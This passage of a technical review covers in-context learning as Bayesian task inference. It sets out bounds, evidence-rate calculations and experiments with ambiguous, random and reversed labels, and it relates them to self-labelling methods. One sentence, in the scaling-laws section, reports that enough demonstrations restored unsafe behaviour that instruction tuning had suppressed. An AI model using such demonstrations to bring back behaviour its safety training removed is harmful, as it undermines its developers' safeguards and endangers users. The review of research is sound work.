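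A trained network can differ considerably from the ideal predictor in the theorem. With the 50-token vocabulary, the LSTM predicted held-out documents slightly less well than the 16-layer transformer, but its in-context accuracy was 11 points higher. How well a network predicts text therefore doesn't determine how well it infers concepts from a prompt. In some versions of the dataset, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format interfered at first. Their results on GINC show that ordinary next-token training can produce this kind of inference. But because they designed the dataset to match their theory, tests on large models are needed to establish whether such inference explains how those models behave.

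### Guarantees for a finite number of examples

A theorem about infinitely many examples gives no figure for a real prompt. Zhang and colleagues obtained a simple finite bound from the averaging formula itself. Take the inputs as given, and let t* be any task. The probability of the whole sequence of labels is a sum over tasks, so it is at least as large as the term for t*:

```
p(all labels) ≥ p(t*) × p(all labels | t*)

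−log p(all labels) ≤ −log p(all labels | t*) + log(1/p(t*))
```

The left side of the second line is the model's total prediction loss. It exceeds the loss of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most log(1/p(t*)). For a task with a prior of one in a thousand, that is 6.9 nats in total, or 0.069 nats per label over 100 labels. The bound needs no distinguishability condition, because it limits only the extra loss from not knowing the task. If two tasks always give the same labels, the model can predict well forever without identifying the right one. The bound also holds for every task at once, so it applies to a spurious task that fits the labels just as it does to the intended one.

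Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave a bound on identifying the task. Their documents can come from any mixture of tasks, not just hidden Markov models, and the language model may be slightly inaccurate. They make four main assumptions about the tasks:

- Passages on either side of a line break are nearly independent, to within a factor c₁.
- Every token always has a probability above some minimum c₂.
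- Every task has a prior of at least c₃.
- The best label leads the alternatives by a sufficient margin.

For n examples of L tokens each, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
p(prompt | rival) / p(prompt | true task) < exp( −(n/2) × [KL − 8 log(1/(c₁c₂))] )

provided that  n > 16 L² × log²(1/c₂) × log(1/δ) / KL²
```

Here KL is the divergence between the two tasks over a whole example. As in the earlier theorem, the evidence about the task must exceed an allowance for the unnatural prompt format. (The main theorem as printed omits the factor of 8 that its supporting lemma requires.) The number of examples required grows only polynomially in the relevant quantities, which is what Wies and colleagues mean by efficient learning.

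Token probabilities add up to 1, so with an alphabet of 50 characters c₂ must be below 1/50, and the allowance is more than 8 ln 50, or 31 nats per example. If two tasks share their inputs and differ only in a one-token label, the divergence between them is always below this allowance. The rival gives every label a probability above c₂, so the divergence is less than log(1/c₂), which is below the allowance even without the factor of 8. The theorem therefore cannot apply to the choice between correctness and endorsement. Wies and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, since the inputs alone can reveal which task is under way. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The harder problem for self-labelling is to choose between two rules for the same inputs, where only the labels can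 distinguish the rules.

A newer result covers that case. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, consider tasks with numerical answers, where the inputs have the same distribution under every task. They split a model's error into the Bayes gap, which is the model's departure from the ideal average over tasks, and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. With K types of task, the part of that uncertainty that comes from not knowing the type is at most:

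```
5B² × [ ((1 − π)/π) × exp(−D × n/2) + (K − 1) × exp(−C × n) ]
```

B is a limit on the size of the answers, and π is the prior of the true type. D, the evidence rate against the closest rival, is the average amount, in nats, by which one more correctly labelled example favours the true type. C also depends on how erratic that evidence is. Any positive evidence rate is enough, because there is no allowance it must exceed, and a low prior only multiplies a term that shrinks exponentially as examples are added. But the setting is simpler, because the model's pretraining data already consists of lists of examples and the prompts look just like that data.

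Wakayama and Suzuki tested this with a GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems. Its error stayed close to the ideal average's error. After a few examples, it also approached the error of a predictor that knew the problem type in advance, though noisier answers slowed this in a version with three types. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) relies on the same split between the two sources of error.

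For language prompts, the nearest equivalent is a theorem in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026). Once the number of examples, n, is large enough, the gap between the model's probability for a label and the true task's probability is at most β × exp(−α × n) + ε. The rate α depends on the rival task that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, and the task prior affects only β. The term ε is the model's departure from the ideal predictor, which more examples don't remove. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed for the bound to hold.

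In Tong and colleagues' analysis, an instruction repeated word for word with every example counts as evidence only once. This would apply to the line "I think this claim is" when it appears in every item of a self-labelling prompt. Its wording can make the intended task more likely from the start, but unlike the evidence from labels, this advantage doesn't grow with the number of items.

### What the guarantees take for granted

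All these results require the intended task to have a nonzero prior. Azizian and Hasan (2025) quantify this in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* without assuming that examples are independent. In their bound, the expected distance between the posterior and the true task falls roughly as log(1/prior)/n, so rarer tasks take longer to identify. If the prior is zero, the error does not vanish, however many examples the prompt contains. A private preference for poems that mention the sun may have a prior close to zero.

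The simplest versions of the theory also imply that the order of the examples doesn't matter. In the update by hand, reading item 2 first would give the same final weights, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Wakayama and Suzuki prove this for the ideal predictor when examples are independent given the task, and note that it can fail when they are not. Trained networks can be very sensitive to order. When Xie and colleagues put the same four GINC examples in all 24 possible orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. Joint inference averages its score over random orders because of such effects.

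The identification results depend most on where the labels come from. KL and D are averages over examples generated by the true task, so they are positive and the evidence accumulates in that task's favour. Wies and colleagues can do without correct labels only because their inputs identify the task. When two tasks share their inputs and the labels come from another source, such as the model's own guesses, the average evidence can favour the wrong task, and more examples would then make the model more confident in it.

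## When does a set of correct labels single out the intended task?

Correct labels single out the intended task once they strongly favour it over every alternative task. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how often the closest alternative would have given a different label.

### The evidence rate

Let t* be the intended task and r a rival that applies to the same inputs. The inputs then cancel out of Bayes' rule, which leaves:

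```
log-odds after n labels = log( p(t*) / p(r) ) + Σᵢ log( p(yᵢ | xᵢ, t*) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, r) )
```

The first term comes from the task prior and is negative if the prior favours the rival. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one label, in nats. The formula omits the transitions between examples, which Xie and colleagues account for, because their effects nearly cancel when two tasks have the same inputs.

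If both tasks give a label the same probability, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An item on which the tasks agree, with equal confidence, therefore adds nothing. The average over all items is:

```
evidence rate = (share of items on which the tasks disagree)
              × (average log-likelihood ratio on those items)
```

Suppose each task gives its favoured label a probability of 0.9. Where the tasks disagree, a label that matches the intended task is nine times as likely under that task as under the rival, so it adds ln 9, or 2.20 nats, of evidence for the intended task. The theorems treat labels as draws from the intended task, so one in ten of these labels matches the rival instead and subtracts 2.20 nats. The average gain is 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats per disagreement.

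Suppose also that the rival starts 10 times likelier, and that the aim is odds of 20 to 1 for the intended task. The labels have to shift the odds by a factor of 200, which takes ln 200 = 5.3 nats, or about three disagreements. The number of labels needed to supply three disagreements depends on how much the tasks overlap:

| Items on which the tasks agree | Evidence rate, in nats per label | Labels for an expected 5.3 nats | Labels for a 95% chance of 20-to-1 odds |
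|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 6 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.088 | 60 | about 180 |
| 99% | 0.018 | 300 | about 900 |

The first row matches the running example, in which the professor endorses the correct solution half the time. The second row would apply if the professor endorsed the correct solution 95% of the time.

The third column gives expected values, but individual prompts vary a lot. With six labels and 50% agreement, the odds reach 20 to 1 only about 48% of the time, because many prompts contain too few disagreements or a misleading label. Near-certainty takes roughly three times as many labels (last column).

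The rival's prior affects the number of labels needed much less than its overlap with the intended task does. If the rival starts out 1,000 times as likely as the intended task, instead of 10 times, the expected numbers of labels rise to 11, 113 and 563, which is less than double. Raising the agreement from 50% to 99% multiplies them by 50. Designers need far fewer labels if they have a particular rival in mind and choose items on which it disagrees with the intended task, such as problems that the professor got wrong. Three such labels provide as much evidence on average as 300 random ones at 99% agreement, and 300 long examples may not fit in a prompt.

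### When correct labels favour the wrong task

Items on which the two tasks agree are neutral evidence only if both tasks give their labels the same probability. In the update worked by hand earlier, the endorsement task gave its labels a probability of 0.95 and the correctness task 0.90. Suppose an expert labels every item correctly. Each item on which the tasks agree then adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054 nats, of evidence for correctness, while each disagreement adds ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89 nats. At 50% agreement, the evidence rate is 1.42 nats per label. At 99% agreement it is −0.025, so more correct labels would raise the model's probability that the task is endorsement.

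With these numbers, the break-even point is disagreement on 1.8% of the items. Below that rate, a rule that is nearly always right, applied confidently, predicts the correct labels better than the right rule applied hesitantly. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the labels contain as many errors as the intended task predicts, which means the average evidence cannot be negative. A model that is unsure of its arithmetic but sure of what the professor endorsed would violate this assumption.

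### Many rivals at once

A model also has to rule out every rival, not just one. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, give a simple bound for rules that produce labels without errors. If a rival disagrees with the true rule on a share δ of the items, the chance that it fits n randomly chosen labels is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over all the rivals gives a number of labels that is sufficient to eliminate them:

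```
sufficient labels = [ ln(number of rivals) + ln(1/η) ] / [ −ln(1 − δ) ]
```

Here η is the accepted risk that some rival survives, and δ is the share of items on which the closest rival disagrees with the intended task (measured separately on positive and negative items, then averaged). With 1,000 rivals and a 5% risk, 194 labels are enough if the closest rival disagrees on 5% of the items, and 986 if it disagrees on 1%. Increasing the number of rivals to a million raises the 194 only to 328. The closeness of the nearest rival therefore affects the label count far more than the number of rivals does. The closest rival also matters most in the theorem by Tong and colleagues, whose exponential rate depends on the rival that is hardest to distinguish from the intended task.

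### What no number of labels can settle

If a rival agrees with the intended task on every available item, the sum in the log-odds stays at zero and the odds stay at the prior. This is a problem only if the two rules differ on items outside the set, since rules that agree everywhere are the same in practice.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the example of the pair "menu: menu" in a prompt for translating English into French. The pair fits both copying and translation, and repeating it a thousand times would not show which is intended. Adding the pair "soldier: soldat" rules out copying. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test, in which the intended task was to pick the even number from a list of two. When every demonstration also fitted "pick the first number" (2 from [2, 5], then 4 from [4, 3]), the model's accuracy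 on the intended task was 0%. Accuracy was 94% when the demonstrations ruled out the first-number rule, such as 4 from [3, 4], so the model could do the task but did not infer it from the ambiguous prompts.

Human labels can be correct and still fit more than one rule. If people label only the claims they can check, "true" and "what a careful person would conclude" give the same label to every claim in the set. More labels from the same people on the same sort of claim cannot distinguish the two rules, which may give different labels to claims that nobody can check.

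This is compatible with a general result in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), which states that adding text to a prompt does not increase the ambiguity of the task on average. The average is over continuations to which the model assigns high probability, and the reduction in ambiguity can be zero. The result concerns the model's remaining uncertainty about the task, so it also allows the model to settle on the wrong one.

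Labels also can't single out the intended task if its prior probability is zero, because multiplying zero by any amount of evidence gives zero. A tiny prior is much easier to overcome. If the intended task starts a million times less likely than its rival, it takes 13.8 nats of evidence to make them equally likely, or about eight examples on which the two tasks disagree, at 1.76 nats each.

Tong and colleagues show that when a task has zero prior, the ideal predictor can only mix the predictions of tasks in its prior, however many demonstrations it is given. They suggest splitting such a task into familiar steps, each of which the model can identify separately. They tested this on seven-digit addition with a small Llama model. A plan built from operations they had trained the model on, including six-digit addition, gave fairly steady confidence from step to step. A plan that required seven-digit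 additions did worse than asking for the answer directly. Errors add up across steps, so one unfamiliar step can spoil the result.

### What the words "True" and "False" contribute

The negation of the intended task labels every true claim "False" and every false claim "True". Unlike most rival tasks, it differs from the intended task on every item, so correct labels rule it out quickly. If the labels were the arbitrary letters X and Y, a model's prior would favour neither direction much, and two correct labels would provide an expected 3.5 nats of evidence, more than the 3.0 needed for 20-to-1 odds.

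The words "True" and "False" make the intended direction more likely before the model has read any labels, because people seldom write "True" after a claim they consider false. When the model is given correct labels, this prior preference reduces the number it needs by only one or two. It would matter more without correct labels, because reversing every label in a set leaves its pattern intact.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) shows roughly how strong this effect can be. It tested eight language models using demonstrations with either correct or systematically reversed labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, classifying sentences from film reviews as "POS" or "NEG", gave the correct label 90.4% of the time without demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correct ones. With eight reversed ones, it still gave the correct label 47.4% of the time, so it followed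 the reversed rule on only about half the items.

If each label supplied ln 9 nats of evidence, eight reversed labels would supply 17.6 nats. The usual meaning of the words would have to start about 43 million times more likely than the reversed one to cancel that evidence. More plausibly, the model extracted much less evidence from each label than the worked example assumes. The prompt's instruction to classify sentiment also supported the usual meaning. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and Krishna Kumar notes earlier findings that much larger models can eventually learn reversed labels.

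An experiment by Tong and colleagues on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model suggests that enough examples can overcome a misleading symbol if the symbol stays the same. They wrote addition problems with a multiplication sign and gave the sums as answers. As the prompt grew from 1 to 50 examples, the model's probabilities for the correct digits of a new sum fluctuated at first and then settled. When the wrong sign changed from one example to the next, the probabilities still fluctuated in long prompts. This matches their theory, in which a fixed misleading symbol reduces the evidence for the intended task by a fixed amount, while varied ones can keep reducing it.

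### Experiments with ambiguous demonstrations

The theory predicts that a model should fall back on its prior when two rules fit a prompt equally well, and that a few examples on which the rules disagree should then be enough to change its answer. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports clear support for the first prediction and much weaker support for the second.

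Two GPT-3 models received prompts with 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every item labelled 1 was a positive film review and every item labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the rule could be sentiment or topic. The test used 1,200 items on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly favoured sentiment over alternatives such as topic, length and punctuation.

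Other preferences depended on the model's training. In one dataset, the standard task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, and the rival feature was whether the text came from government documents or fiction. The base model followed the source on 87.9% of the test items, while a version trained to follow instructions did so on 28.7%. Self-labelling usually starts from a base model, in which a rule that people find obvious may therefore have a low prior.

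Si and colleagues next replaced half of the demonstrations with items on which the features implied different labels. By the calculation in the worked example, eight such items provide about 14 nats of evidence, enough to override any moderate preference. Across datasets, however, the base model's agreement with the standard task rose only from 39.5% to 52.4% (excluding sentiment, which it already favoured). When the labels on these items matched the alternative features instead, agreement with those features rose from 46.9% to 65.5%.

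Informative label words sometimes did more than these extra disagreements. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words describing the text's source raised the instruction-trained model's use of that feature from 28.7% to 95.5%, whereas disagreements raised it to 66.0%. Label words didn't help with features such as sentence length, where they lowered agreement by 4.5 percentage points and disagreements raised it by 12.8. Familiar words seem to help a model find a rule that it already associates with them, so "True" should help with factual correctness more than with a designer's private standard.

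*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) compared models directly with an ideal learner. Each sentence in the test had two features that might determine its label, X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The ideal learner guesses until the examples rule out the wrong feature and then makes no mistakes. On 720 prompts of 20 examples each, every model did much worse than the ideal learner, although the best one did better than the human participants.

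Training removed part of the shortfall. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four features and tested it on two others. The fine-tuned model matched the best model, which had been far ahead. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. Models can apparently learn the general skill of using the examples that distinguish two rules, which these models had not learned well from ordinary text prediction.

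These GPT-3 models are obsolete, but newer models also do better with informative examples. Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. They took demonstrations either from ten pairs that pointed clearly to one rule, such as a country and its distinctive national sport, or from ten that fitted several rules. With eight demonstrations, the larger model scored 60% with the clear pairs and 20% with the ambiguous ones. Going from two demonstrations to eight raised its score by 18 points with the clear pairs and lowered it by 6 with the ambiguous ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two pools contained different countries and sports and may have differed in other ways. In a similar test on people associated with companies, the larger model's accuracy with clear pairs fell from 94% to 85% as demonstrations were added, which the theory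 doesn't predict.

### Exact posteriors and trained transformers

To remove these uncertainties, Tong and colleagues built a test in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* for which they could calculate the correct posterior. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 16. The hidden task is to add, subtract or multiply them modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The three tasks are equally likely under the prior, but the true one is always addition. Each demonstration shows the correct answer with probability 0.95 and otherwise one of the 16 wrong answers at random.

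The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three tasks, so it provides no evidence. For 242 of the 289 possible pairs, the three answers all differ. Tong and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations that came from these 242 identifying pairs and filled the rest of the prompt with (0, 0). The evidence rate follows from the same formula as before:

```
evidence rate = share of identifying pairs × (0.95 − 0.003125) × ln(0.95 / 0.003125)
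              = share of identifying pairs × 5.41 nats
```

The figure 0.003125 is the chance of any particular wrong answer (0.05/16). Each identifying pair provides about three times as much evidence as a disagreement in the true-or-false example, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to produce the observed answer by chance. In simulations with 2,000 prompts per condition, evidence accumulated at rates within 0.8% of those calculated.

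They also trained five small transformers on this family of tasks and measured how often the models misidentified the operation. The table compares the models' error with that of the exact posterior, which is the weight it leaves on the two wrong operations.

| Share of identifying pairs | Learner | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Exact posterior | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.00000001 |
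| 25% | Transformers | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.048 |
| 50% | Exact posterior | 0.35 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |
| 50% | Transformers | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 100% | Exact posterior | 0.04 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100% | Transformers | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The theory predicted which prompts would be easier for the transformers, but it greatly underestimated how many examples they would need. More examples and a larger share of identifying pairs both reduced the transformers' error, with one slight exception at 64 examples. When every pair was identifying, the exact posterior's error was below 5% after one example, while the transformers needed between 8 and 16 examples to reach that level.

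In the rows for the exact posterior, most of the remaining error comes from prompts that happen to contain no identifying pair. One identifying pair with the correct answer multiplies the odds of the intended task by 304, so one is usually enough to resolve the task. When a quarter of pairs are identifying on average, 10% of prompts with eight examples and 1% of those with 16 contain none.

### Predicting labels without recovering the rule

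The modular arithmetic test had only three candidate rules. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu and colleagues) used tens of thousands and checked by computer whether the labels identified the right one. Each item has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and is labelled "HELP" or "HURT". A typical rule is that an item helps if attributes 1, 2 and 4 are all low or medium. Other rules require at least one of several conditions, at least two of three, or at least three of four. Attributes outside the rule don't affect the label, and the model isn't told which attributes matter.

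Each of the 48 rules had prompts of 100 and 200 correctly labelled demonstrations. The computer listed every possible rule of the same form and discarded those that contradicted a label. Only the true rule remained in 47 of the 48 cases with 100 demonstrations, and in all 48 with 200.

A few close rivals delay identification more than many distant ones. For rules requiring at least three of four conditions, a median of 41,537 rivals remained after five demonstrations and four remained after 30. For rules requiring any one of four conditions, 95 remained after five and one after 30. Yet these rules took longer to identify, with medians of 31 and 52 demonstrations in two sets of prompts, compared with 26 and 32 for the three-of-four rules. The choice of demonstrations accounted for 72–96% of the variation in how many were needed, more than the rule itself did.

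In these prompts, the demonstrations often determined the labels of new items before they identified the rule. All the rules still consistent with the evidence agreed on a given test item after a median of 7 to 21 demonstrations. One hundred demonstrations determined the labels of 99.9% of the test items, so an ideal learner would have made almost no mistakes.

Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters did much worse. They predicted 67–83% of the labels correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to state the rule and then applied that rule mechanically, it predicted only 50–63% correctly. No model listed exactly the right attributes. They typically named nearly every attribute, with averages between 6.6 and 7.5. The models were much better at applying a rule than finding one, and labelled 76–100% of items correctly when given the true rule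 in ordinary words.

The models' failure to state the rule does not by itself refute the Bayesian account, because the rule a model states may not reflect how it computes its predictions. The prediction errors are harder to reconcile with that account, because the labels already determined the correct answer to almost all the test items. The four models date from 2024 and January 2025, and the rules are artificial combinations that probably have very low priors. Factual correctness is a far more familiar concept, so these results are weak evidence about how easily a model would recognise it.

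Liu and colleagues also showed that a much smaller model could learn to use the same kind of evidence. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 rules, training it both to state the rule and to predict labels. On rules with new combinations of attributes, its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%, and the share of rules it stated correctly rose from zero to 97%. When trained only to state rules, it stated nearly as many correctly, but its predictions fell to chance.

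## How closely do real language models follow the theory?

In the tests described so far, language models needed many more examples than an ideal learner, though they usually did better when the examples were more informative. The models could be imperfect Bayesian learners or doing something simpler that gives similar results. Researchers first tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models wrong labels.

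### Random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones in prompts with 16 demonstrations. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Two other changes had larger effects. Swapping the inputs for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input.

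This fits the idea that models recognise a task they already know. A list of film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", suggests that the task is sentiment classification, even if the labels are assigned at random. Prompts with random labels are therefore a natural baseline for any self-labelling method.

The small loss is also compatible with Bayesian updating. On average, random labels don't favour a rule over its reverse, but they do favour the explanation that the labels are random, by about 0.5 nats per label if the rule gives its labels a probability of 0.9. An ideal learner that considered this explanation would become less confident, but its most probable answer would usually stay the same, and the scores depended only on that answer.

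Results with deliberately wrong labels are harder to reconcile with the theory. For GPT-J on multiple-choice questions, and for a GPT-2 model given extra training for in-context learning, demonstrations with only wrong labels kept 92–100% of the benefit of correct ones. In theory, 16 wrong labels on a two-label task should supply about 35 nats of evidence for the reversed rule, but these models seem to have made little use of which label went with which input. On classification, however, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points.

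Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested task recognition and task learning separately. Task recognition needs only the inputs and the label words, while task learning depends on which label goes with which input. They compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers, whose meaning the model could learn only from the input-label pairs. They used 16 classification datasets and three model families, with models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

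With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer, though even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steeply with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct natural ones. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels also widened as models grew. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, so their finding that correct labels hardly matter does not hold for larger ones.

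*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found a similar change with reversed labels. Small models kept answering according to the usual meaning of the words, while large ones could follow the reversed demonstrations. Instruction tuning strengthened the ability to learn mappings, but it strengthened the influence of word meaning more. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that even large models usually performed significantly worse with reversed labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as the model could take.

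The Bayesian account predicts that a model can follow a familiar rule at first and later switch to an unfamiliar one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) illustrates this with sums in which a question mark replaces the plus sign and every answer is one more than the ordinary sum. The model starts with ordinary addition, which has a much higher prior, and switches to the new rule as it sees more examples.

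Whether task learning goes beyond the theory depends on what counts as a task. Pan and colleagues note that a model might connect a new mapping to concepts from its original training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Labelling pleasant sentences "foo", for example, combines a familiar distinction with an arbitrary name. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment by Raventós and others in which transformers trained on a few linear functions behaved like an ideal Bayesian choosing among those functions, while transformers trained on many behaved like ordinary regression and could fit new functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during the pretraining of language models, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

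Newer models still have trouble with structure that exists only in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid and showed four open models long walks between neighbouring words. The models' internal activations came to reflect the grid. But when a few examples then defined a rule such as "move two steps down", accuracy reached only about 40% on the smaller grid and was lower on most other layouts. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so difficulty with the rule was only part of the problem. Leading reasoning models did better, but not reliably. A model could have the same difficulty with a designer's private standard, which it would have to learn entirely from the labels.

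### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Accuracy is a weak test of the theory because many procedures can produce the same answers. A stricter test is whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

Suppose a model gives the label "True" a probability of 0.40 for item B. Then suppose it labels item A first and adds that label to the prompt. If it labels A "True", which has probability 0.60, the probability of "True" for B becomes 0.80. If it labels A "False", which has probability 0.40, the probability of "True" for B becomes 0.10. The average probability of "True" for B is then 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.52, up from 0.40.

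For a Bayesian learner, the average would have stayed at 0.40 (assuming the text of item A doesn't reveal the task). The model's guess about A came from information it already had, so the guess adds no new information. Each guess can move the next prediction, but the movements should cancel out on average, which is called the martingale property. This matters for self-labelling because those methods also feed a model its own labels, and if the average prediction drifts, the model is updating on its own guesses as if they were new evidence.

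The martingale property is closely related to exchangeability, which means that the probability of a set of labelled examples doesn't depend on their order. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden task had been drawn from a prior and then used to generate each example independently. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) therefore applies de Finetti's formula to a transformer only if its predictions are exchangeable. Checking that the next prediction stays the same when the demonstrations are shuffled is not a sufficient test, because a model can pass it and still violate the martingale property (*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, 2025).

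Order effects are a problem for any objective that treats the labels as having one joint probability. With the numbers above, and some more for the opposite order, the better of two labellings depends on which item comes first:

| Order | Both items "True" | Both items "False" |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
| B, then A | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 |

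Coherence, the log-probability of the whole set computed label by label, would rank these labellings differently in the two orders. Averaging over random orders, as joint inference does, avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but the average is no longer the log-probability of any single distribution. Mutual predictability adds up separate predictions, and there may be no joint distribution that agrees with all of them. Repeated relabelling has the same problem. Gibbs sampling is guaranteed to sample from the joint distribution only if one exists, and without one the outcome can depend on the order of the updates.

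Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the martingale test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4. The models read a series of random outcomes and then continued it. When they read 50 biased coin flips and added 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Deviations became more frequent when the models added 100 flips. With 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease.

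Falck and colleagues also checked the models' confidence. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks at a known rate as flips accumulate. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. The 170-billion-parameter GPT-3 and Mistral came closer. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips. Self-labelling with base models may therefore be less affected by these departures from Bayesian behaviour.

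The failures rule out exact Bayesian inference about independent examples, but not every Bayesian account. Order carries information in ordinary documents, so a model that has learned this well should be sensitive to order. A successor, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), drops the assumption of exchangeability and applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to one question. If the property holds there, the model's predictions must converge.

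Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test but argue that this adds little prediction loss. They show that a model's expected extra loss over a Bayesian reference is the sum of its divergences from that reference at each step. This extra loss splits into the error that remains after averaging over orderings and a penalty for using a single ordering. On sequences of 256 random zeros and ones, the extra loss on the next symbol was only 0.014 nats for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.008 nats for the one with 14 billion.

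On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, changing the order of eight demonstrations typically moved the 7-billion-parameter model's probability for the right answer by 0.016. Averaging over 16 orders barely helped. Of the 359 questions answered wrongly after averaging, 319 were also answered wrongly in every order. The order effects came from the part of the network that encodes each token's position, and they disappeared in small transformers trained without it.

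These figures are reassuring about prediction, but less so about choosing between labellings. An error of 0.014 nats per label would add up to 3.5 nats over 256 labels, and two competing labellings might differ by less than that. Chlon and colleagues measured loss on data drawn from the reference process, whereas a self-labelling search looks for the highest-scoring labels, including any whose scores are inflated by the model's inconsistencies. The coin flips and digits in both studies also test how well a model estimates a frequency, which is simpler than choosing between correctness and a professor's endorsement.

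### Fitting a Bayesian learning curve

If the theory is roughly right, it should predict how quickly a model improves as examples are added. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of the next correct example after n earlier ones:

```
p(next) = [ ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1) ] / [ ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn) ]
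```

The prior of the demonstrated task is ρ₊, and P₊ is the probability that this task gives to its own examples. For the other tasks, ρ₋ is their prior and P₋ is the probability they give to those same examples. Each example counts as K ideal updates, so K measures efficiency. With a prior of 1%, P₊ = 0.9 and P₋ = 0.1, an ideal learner (K = 1) puts half its weight on the right task after about two examples, while a learner with K = 0.1 needs about 21.

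Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues, and fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve. The formula predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. The fitted values were also plausible, with roughly equal priors, as in the dataset, and a higher K for longer examples.

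All the formulas fitted seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models (1 to 405 billion parameters) about equally well. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.160 to 0.168 for the alternatives. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning.

Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports a more modest use of the formula. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough demonstrations brought the behaviour back. So a low prior can mean that a task is hard to evoke with few examples, even though the model can still perform it. However, prior and ability can't always be separated. On the artificial data, training the models to prefer one task over the others also changed how well they predicted each task, and every formula then fitted less well.

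### When the labels themselves take over

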